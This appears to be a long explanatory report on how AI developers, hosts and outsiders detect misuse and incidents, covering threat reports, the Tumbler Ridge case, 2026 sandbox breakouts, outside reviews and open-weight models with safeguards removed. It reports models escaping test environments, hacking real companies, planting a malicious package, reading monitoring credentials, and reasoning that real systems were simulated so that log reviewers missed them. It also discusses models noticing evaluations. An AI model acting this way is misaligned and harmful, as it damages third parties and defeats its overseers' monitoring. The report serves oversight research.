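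| Fake news for rural voters in Bangladesh | No date given | Internal investigation; no date given | 29 accounts and at least 1,500 headlines | Bans; details shared with social media platforms |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Fake news site registered in May 2026 | Internal detection; no date given | About 1,000 fake social media accounts | Ban; search for related activity |
| A covert platform for virus researchers | No date given | Classifier blocked a request in May 2026 | Dozens of researchers | Bans; warnings to other AI companies and governments |

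The French case is the only one of the five with enough dates to estimate a delay. The sites published almost identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025. Since the report covers only operations disrupted from December onward, at least 11 weeks seem to have passed before Anthropic stopped this one. Anthropic describes this as early because few real readers had engaged with the articles. That is a reasonable standard for propaganda, but 11 weeks would be very late to stop a cyberattack. In other cases in the report, attackers went from first access to serious data theft or full control of a victim's cloud systems within hours.

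In the virus case, a live classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Claude gave no help with the request, but the block led investigators to a service that was secretly giving researchers in unsupported countries access to American models. Anthropic doesn't claim that these researchers meant any harm. A failed attempt can still be a useful signal, as a near miss is in aviation, and a company that counted only successful misuse would have missed this one.

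### What the threat reports can't show

The number of cases in these reports doesn't show how well monitoring works, because the reports can't show what share of misuse it catches. Nor can they show whether misuse is rising. A case appears only if Anthropic detected it, or if someone else did and told the company. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't a representative sample even of the misuse it knows about. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with spontaneous reports of side effects, although they can compare them with prescription data and hospital studies.

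A lack of detected misuse is also hard to interpret. Only one case of misuse in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The reason may be stronger safeguards on those models, lighter use, or misuse that was better hidden.

Tips from outsiders can be used to estimate roughly how much misuse a provider misses. If independent researchers discovered 20 misuse operations and the provider had already found 12 of them, we could estimate that it catches about 60% of operations of that kind. This estimate would probably be too high, since researchers and providers are both more likely to find conspicuous operations, but it would be more informative than a list of successes. The Central African case counts as one operation that an outside group found first. Providers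 could publish the full count of such cases without revealing anything about individual users.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

A provider can also detect a danger and decide not to tell anyone. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. A human reviewer examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police and decided against it. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

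OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules then required for a referral. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. The ban had therefore closed the one account OpenAI was watching, while the shooter kept using ChatGPT through another.

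In this case the classifier and the handover to a human reviewer both worked. The failures came later, in deciding whom to tell and in linking accounts. Better detection would not have fixed the decision about whom to tell.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for a conversation to count as a sign of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules. The letter says the company began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI didn't answer. The date matters because a company that changes its threshold can apply the new one to cases it has already closed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports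 that Solomon, the minister, asked for something close to this in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the police.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised that the company didn't call the police, but writing a general rule for when providers should do so is harder than judging one case in hindsight. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of their owners go on to attack someone. Referring every account would send the police 9,995 people who would not have attacked anyone. Referring only those who name a target and a date would avoid nearly all of these false alarms but might miss all five attackers. The best threshold depends on what the police do with a referral, because many more false alarms are acceptable if they quietly check whether someone owns guns than if they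 make an armed visit.

Outsiders are still trying to establish what OpenAI knew. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing. A provider that hosts a model holds the best evidence of both the model's behaviour and the provider's own mistakes, which gives it a reason to delay sharing that evidence.

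### Misuse that is hard to see

Some customers have *zero-data-retention* contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A live classifier can still block a request, but nobody can search the logs later to reconstruct what happened. The virus researchers' platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that retained no data.

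Resale hides who is using a model. A developer may see little of what happens when another company hosts its model, as in the example of Mistral's model on Microsoft's cloud. Unauthorised resellers are worse because they conceal their customers on purpose. Anthropic found one account relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Counting flags per account works badly in such cases because two flags on one account might come from different people.

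When attackers use stolen access, investigators are led to the wrong person. Software usually reaches a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and determines which customer is billed. Criminals search public code, apps and websites for keys that customers have exposed by accident. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and switched between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the logs would have recorded the requests accurately but attributed them to the customer whose key was stolen.

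Legitimate security work looks much like an attack. Testers scan networks and write exploits with the owner's permission, but that permission may not appear in the conversation. The espionage group took advantage of this by posing as a security firm. One attacker in the 2026 report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies it was also extorting. Confirming that a customer does security research therefore doesn't rule out that the customer is also an attacker.

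Biology raises the same difficulty. At the reseller with a dozen clients, one customer had Claude draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In other cases, no single request is suspicious. Anthropic banned a user who was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers in breach of European trade controls. Most of the user's requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers.

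A provider may also monitor some of its models less strictly than others. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in an unsupported country had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged that these two models gave only limited help, so the safeguards had reduced the harm, but the misuse continued for several weeks on the models with looser blocking.

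Finally, most of the damage happens outside the provider's systems. Anthropic can watch someone write propaganda before any social media company sees it. But once the material is published, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies to find out who read it. The operators of the Malaysian platform kept a dashboard showing millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify the figures.

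### The privacy objection

Monitoring everyone means that software, and sometimes staff, will read what hundreds of millions of people write, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Many of them talk to chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. British Columbia's privacy regulator, the OIPC, warns in *About generative AI tools* that the company behind a tool may store what users type and share it without their knowledge, and that users may be unable to have it deleted. Removing names from the logs only partly solves the problem, because researchers have studied ways to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

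Monitoring also has a safety drawback. Someone having violent or suicidal thoughts may be less willing to talk about them if the conversation could lead to a police visit, and some users might move to tools that nobody monitors. Either response would lower the capture rate that monitoring was supposed to raise.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that providers don't need people to read very much. In the worked example, staff would have to open about 10,000 harmless conversations a day if they checked every flag from the live detector, but only about 100 if they checked just the flags left after the second automated review. The second review therefore protects privacy as well as saving labour. A provider can also require more evidence for more serious actions, because refusing to answer a harmless question only annoys the user a little, while a mistaken police referral could do them serious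 harm. OpenAI has promised the Canadian government more transparency about its referrals, which would help outsiders judge how often they are mistaken.

These replies address who reads the logs now. They are less convincing about later access, because a company can't promise that stored conversations will stay private. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, except for exchanges about making weapons and explosives and other narrow redactions. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and an American statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but the judge found the company hadn't shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The case is unusual because the user is dead, much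 of the material had already appeared in the press, and nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, but other litigants may try to obtain other people's logs.

Deleting logs quickly would reduce this risk but make slow harms harder to detect. The shooting came more than seven months after the ban, and a flaw in model-written code can also go unnoticed for months. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have nothing to search in either case. One compromise is to delete most conversations quickly and keep the flagged ones for longer. In the worked example, keeping the conversations that the live detector flagged would preserve 90 of each day's 100 harmful conversations while storing only about 0.1% of the total. The ten that the detector missed would be deleted, including any that involved a kind of harm nobody had thought to look for.

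## Internal use and access for vetted users

In theory, internal use should give the earliest detection. The developer knows every user, keeps every log and can switch the model off without asking anyone. It can also search the logs without reading customers' private conversations, so a capture rate close to 100% seems achievable.

The main worry about limiting a model to internal use is that few outsiders can notice what the developer misses. Staff also use a model differently from the public, because much of their work is testing or writing code. And a developer that discovers something embarrassing has an interest in keeping quiet about it. Some of these arguments can be checked against developers' accounts of incidents in 2026, when models under test broke into real companies' systems.

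### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of commands in closed environments meant to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Agents found flaws in an internal service for fetching software, used them to reach the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. Most of this activity came from a research model that only a small number of employees used.

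Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring software flagged it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, before Hugging Face knew whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led its staff to the test. A day later, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

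That is a delay of nine days from the first break-in. OpenAI would probably have discovered its part in the intrusion without Hugging Face's announcement, because its own monitoring raised the July 19 alert. But the problem is bigger than a nine-day delay, because OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour since May.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | No response described |
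| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | The software service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity linked to the same service | Stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

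OpenAI had at least three warning signs before the break-in, and its responders investigated two of them. They treated each as a security fault to repair. The people in charge of incident response didn't realise that agents were communicating with each other or understand why that mattered. As with the Tumbler Ridge account, the failure came after detection, when staff had to decide what the information meant and who needed to know.

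Better reporting rules might have helped. If AI developers had to report a single unexpected event within 15 days, as American drug companies do for serious reactions, OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator about the May internet access by around June 10, a month before the break-in. But a regulator receiving hundreds of such reports might also have failed to see why this one was important.

### Anthropic's four incidents

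OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs, began on July 23 and turned up three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the system of Irregular, an outside testing partner, gave it access.

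Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

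The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence could have been in Anthropic's logs for three months or more before anyone read it. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic hadn't yet been able to reach the third. PyPI's own security software had removed the malicious package in under an hour, but that apparently didn't lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

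The fourth incident took even longer to detect. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a similar test. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the July review missed the logs of this incident, and staff found them in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

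Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed a case involving three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

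| Model and developer | When it happened | Who noticed first | Delay before the developer knew | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6, Anthropic | January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering logs for METR | Six to eight months | Anthropic, September 9 |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | April to July; exact date unknown | Anthropic, in its log review | Unknown; under four months | Anthropic, July 30 |
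| Mythos 5, Anthropic | April to July; exact date unknown | PyPI's software removed the package; Anthropic later found the cause | Unknown; under four months | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Research model, Anthropic | April to July; exact date unknown | Anthropic, in its log review | Unknown; under four months | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, the victim | Nine days | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 |
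| Mythos 5, in a UK government test | Unknown | Apparently the UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | The institute, August 4 |
| Meta model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Meta confirmed it; press reports in August |
| Gemini, Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google confirmed it; press reports in September |

This table can't establish that developers usually notice first, because it leaves out any incident that neither the developer nor the victim noticed. The cases are also connected. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and it then found four incidents. Had OpenAI kept quiet, Anthropic might have left its logs unread for much longer. A company that stays silent therefore harms detection across the industry, even when it has already fixed its own problem.

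The same table gives some evidence against the fear that companies will stay silent about incidents. Anthropic found three incidents, which two of the victims hadn't noticed, and voluntarily disclosed them six days later. But the OpenAI case was already attracting a lot of attention, and it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have disclosed them without that attention.

### Why complete logs weren't enough

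Anthropic and OpenAI both had the records they needed, but neither company detected its incidents early.

Part of the explanation is that both companies watched their experiments less closely than their products. They had turned off the normal safeguards on purpose, because software that blocks hacking would also block a hacking test. OpenAI monitored the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than research runs. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July.

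Both estimates benefit from hindsight, since the companies knew what they were looking for. Anthropic's classifiers also raise too many alarms to be useful in cybersecurity tests, where nearly everything looks like an attack. They would have flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three cases.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also made log review less effective. Anthropic replayed the incidents through a system in which one Claude model reviews another's logs after the event. The system flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet around it was simulated, and the reviewing model accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the system flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

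Hiding the reasoning doesn't always work, however. The reviewing system caught the unreleased research model's incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm, and flagged nothing in the commands and results alone. A developer may need to run checks both with and without the reasoning and accept the extra false alarms.

Monitoring tools can also become targets. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 secrets stored on the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Unlike a drug, which can't interfere with the database that records its side effects, a model may be able to interfere with the logs used to study it. A developer that relies on its own logs has to protect them from the model, which is a reason to send a copy somewhere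 the model can't reach.

A developer's first explanation of an incident may be wrong even after it reads the logs. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' behaviour, because the models had treated the real internet as part of an exercise. By September, it had changed its mind. Its researchers had shown each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company also concluded that it had made strong claims about the model's beliefs too soon, which it attributed to wanting to disclose quickly. Early disclosure is still useful if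 the company keeps investigating and publishes a correction, as Anthropic did.

### What outside reviewers can see

Developers can make up for the lack of outside observers by inviting some in, but how much this helps depends on the terms. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the reviewers received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates in scope, which began on June 26, and excluded its own investigation process. The reviewers therefore couldn't assess the warning in May or explain why staff had reacted as they did to later warnings.

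METR also needs developers to invite it back. Its investigators acknowledge that they worried their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after a serious incident, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess in METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, mostly because they thought Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to cause it, rather than because they expected its training or safeguards to prevent it. They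 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's monitoring matter most here. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

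Giving investigators more access doesn't necessarily give the public more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR had much greater access this time, but Anthropic was less open with the public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

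Outside reviewers also depend on the developer knowing where to look. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the same four companies whose models were later found to have entered real systems. The January incident had already happened when the assessment began, but Anthropic wouldn't discover it for about another six months.

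### When a model suspects a test

Even perfect monitoring of a small trial may reveal little about ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a trial. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

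As an extreme example, suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials and sees no misbehaviour. If every trial were informative, the risk per trial would probably be below 0.3%, by the rule of three. But suppose the model classified 960 of the trials as possible tests and would misbehave only in situations it did not classify that way. Then only the other 40 trials are informative, and they are compatible with a risk of about 7% in ordinary use, if the model rarely classifies ordinary use as a possible test. The developer would need 25,000 such trials, again with no misbehaviour, to lower that upper limit to 0.3%.

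The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. But good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence than it appears, and more trials of the same kind won't make it stronger. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than it thinks.

Models can also behave worse when they treat their surroundings as fake. In the summer's incidents, the models attacked real companies partly because they treated the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later built an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two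 newer models did so only when they had correctly written that their surroundings were fake.

A test could therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage the model to assume it is in a simulation, since many training tasks are simulations and the model may learn to guess this when it is unsure. The imitation was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so 33% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary customers.

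Logs of real work avoid much of this difficulty because nobody has to invent a convincing setting. This is one advantage of gradual release over more laboratory testing, provided that the early users are numerous and typical enough.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

AI developers have used gradual release as a precaution since 2019. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November of that year, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The delay gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions and, under agreements with OpenAI, the larger ones. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI reported that people found the model's writing fairly convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

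The staged release of GPT-2 helped research into what might go wrong, but it was a poor way to detect incidents because OpenAI published the weights at each stage. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and admitted customers from a waiting list.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic announced two versions of the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

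Because both versions came out on the same day, the vetted customers can't serve as an early warning for the public. Vetting here determines who may use a more permissive product. It might still help detection if a security researcher using Mythos ran into behaviour that Fable's safeguards would have blocked, because Anthropic could then correct the underlying model before someone found a way around those safeguards. A higher rate of harm among Mythos customers than among public users would be hard to interpret, because the two groups differ in both vetting and safeguards.

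Internal testing has the best-documented record of finding problems before wider release. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the summer's misbehaviour in its model reports. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical. These findings identified the type of problem, but Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of anything as severe as the Mythos 5 incident. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. Its testing, like the clozapine registry, was careful but covered only the dangers people had anticipated.

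In at least one case, Anthropic saw a warning before release and discounted it. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation seen between earlier training runs. Employees also found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The decision was defensible on the evidence at the time, because a small test can't easily distinguish a slightly worse model from an unlucky result. Employees' preferences were also a poor guide, because a model that never gives up can be pleasant to use on most tasks and still behave badly on those it should abandon.

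There is much less evidence that vetted customers find problems before the public does. Outside testers have found some, including the UK institute's Mythos 5 incident, but they are looking for faults, whereas most customers are trying to get work done. A developer that wants early warnings from vetted access probably has to recruit some users for that purpose and give them a quick way to report what they see. It also has to decide in advance what kind of report would delay the wider release. OpenAI's responders had no such rule in June, when they traced an alert to the right test and let the test continue.

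## Who notices problems with open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI could reconstruct the summer's break-ins because they had the logs. A developer that has published its model's weights usually has no logs, user identities or record of changes, and it can't count its users. It may release a filter or monitoring tool with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily disable it.

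The site that distributes the model may not be much help either. In *Analytics for model downloads*, an older thread on Hugging Face's forum, James had a model with a million downloads and "no way of answering" people who asked how it was being used. The reply was that Hugging Face didn't log which user downloaded which model, for privacy reasons.

European rules largely accept this loss of information. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's code of practice acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. For open-weight models, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on the model.

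### What other people can still see

Several other groups can each see part of what happens.

| Observer | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | Requests for files, uploads of altered copies, complaints | What people do with the model afterwards |
| Company hosting the model | Accounts, prompts and replies, if it keeps them | Copies running elsewhere |
| Security firm | Malicious software, attacks on clients, adverts on criminal forums | Whether a model helped, and which one |
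| Victim | The harm | The model and often the culprit |
| Police | Files and saved prompts on a seized computer | People they have no reason to suspect |
| Researcher or journalist | The model's behaviour in tests; public apps and model pages | Private use |

Hosting companies are best placed to notice problems, but most downloads are of fairly small models, many of which can run on a personal computer without a hosting company. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly 75% of downloads. Hosts can also choose not to monitor use. One start-up sells access to a version of the Chinese company Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that no longer refuses requests, and advertises on its website that it retains no data by default.

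Download sites depend mostly on complaints. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that Hugging Face doesn't proactively stop people from publishing models without safeguards and intervenes only when users report them. This kind of spontaneous reporting is weak here because someone who went looking for a model without safeguards is unlikely to complain about finding one.

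A site that wanted to look for problems more actively could start with a handful of accounts. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) studied models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and the compressed copies that other people make to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. 10a Labs also found that the pages of finished apps reveal more about use than the models' pages do. An app's page may advertise that the app writes malware, while a model's page may mention only that the model answers everything.

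### Why download counts are a poor measure of exposure

Download counts can overstate or understate how many people could cause or suffer harm with a model. Lambert and Brand explain that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the figures, especially for small models. But a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, and Hugging Face's figures leave out downloads from other sites.

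The same download count can correspond to very different rates of reported harm. Suppose Hugging Face records a million downloads of a model and investigators learn of three harms. If automated systems made nearly all of those downloads and only 10,000 people use the model, the rate is about 1 reported harm per 3,300 users. If one of the downloads was by a company that uses the model to serve five million customers, the rate is less than 1 per 1.6 million.

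Hugging Face has somewhat better download data than it publishes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the site's download history since 2020, used internal data from which the company had removed duplicates, and it describes the public counts as less precise. The figures that publishers normally get aren't adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers anonymised records of individual requests, but only as an add-on to an expensive business plan. For organisations that want to check on their own staff, Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows how much data each member downloaded but not which models.

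Records of actual use can differ from download counts. By March 2026, people and machines had downloaded Meta's Llama models 476 million times. Yet in January no Llama model was among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and counts the text they process. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical users either, and someone running Llama at home wouldn't appear in its data. Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures are strongly correlated, which makes downloads a reasonable guide to which models are popular. But estimating the risk per user requires the number of users, which nobody knows.

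### Models without safeguards

Altered models are easier to count than their users, but the totals depend heavily on the definition. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the online publication Transformer in November that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Guézennec (2026), a French web consultant, got a higher number in the guide *IA sans censure (abliterated)* by searching model names for just one of the usual terms.

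| Source | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 altered originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Models that someone deliberately altered, and repackaged versions |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three kinds of tag |
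| Guézennec | September 2026 | 8,159 | Models with one term in their name |

Adding 10a Labs' copies to its originals makes the first two totals almost the same, but this is probably a coincidence. Lin and colleagues count the original Mistral 7B, which had more than 19 million downloads, because its developer released it without safeguards, but 10a Labs' definition would exclude it. 10a Labs also used a language model to classify the pages it found and didn't have people check the results, so the error rate is unknown.

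The growth in altered originals is clearer than their total number. Before November 2025, developers published about 89 a month. Then someone released a tool that automated most of the work, and the average rose to about 338 a month. The number of people publishing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

However, an altered model isn't itself an incident. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that anyone intended either use. Security testers have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, and the developer of one alteration tool told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 apps that used or recommended an altered model. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious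 and the rest as ambiguous. The apps averaged about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, so most probably attracted little interest.

Copies of altered models may be a bigger problem for investigators than the originals. People repackage each altered model an average of 2.4 times, often under another account, and the copies stay online if the site removes the original. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms. This makes it even harder to tell which version a report refers to.

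### What outsiders can find without permission

The strongest argument that open release helps detection is that anyone can look for problems. Researchers can run an open model as often as they can afford, examine its internal workings and alter it to see how dangerous it could become. Others can then repeat the experiment on the same version. With a hosted model, outsiders can do only what the host allows. METR, for example, needed an invitation to study OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

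The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that testing only a model's replies can't show auditors what would happen if someone modified it. The institute considers audits with full access to the model one of the two most important ways to manage the risks of open release, along with filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

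Outsiders have learned a lot about GLM-5.3 in this way. Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's summer incidents, found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, ran tests in September. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in another set of tests after Anthropic removed the model's safeguards. A competitor could run the browser test on a hosted model by paying for access, but would normally need the weights to remove the safeguards.

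Outside tests matter more when the developer publishes little. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded models for five kinds of safeguard specific to open weights, such as tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. They found none of the five in the documents for GLM-4.5, an earlier Z.AI model, though Z.AI may have used some without reporting them.

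But outsiders can be slower than the people who alter models. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August. By August 31 the start-up that retains no data was selling its altered version, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Anthropic published its results in September, and Irregular published its own at the end of October.

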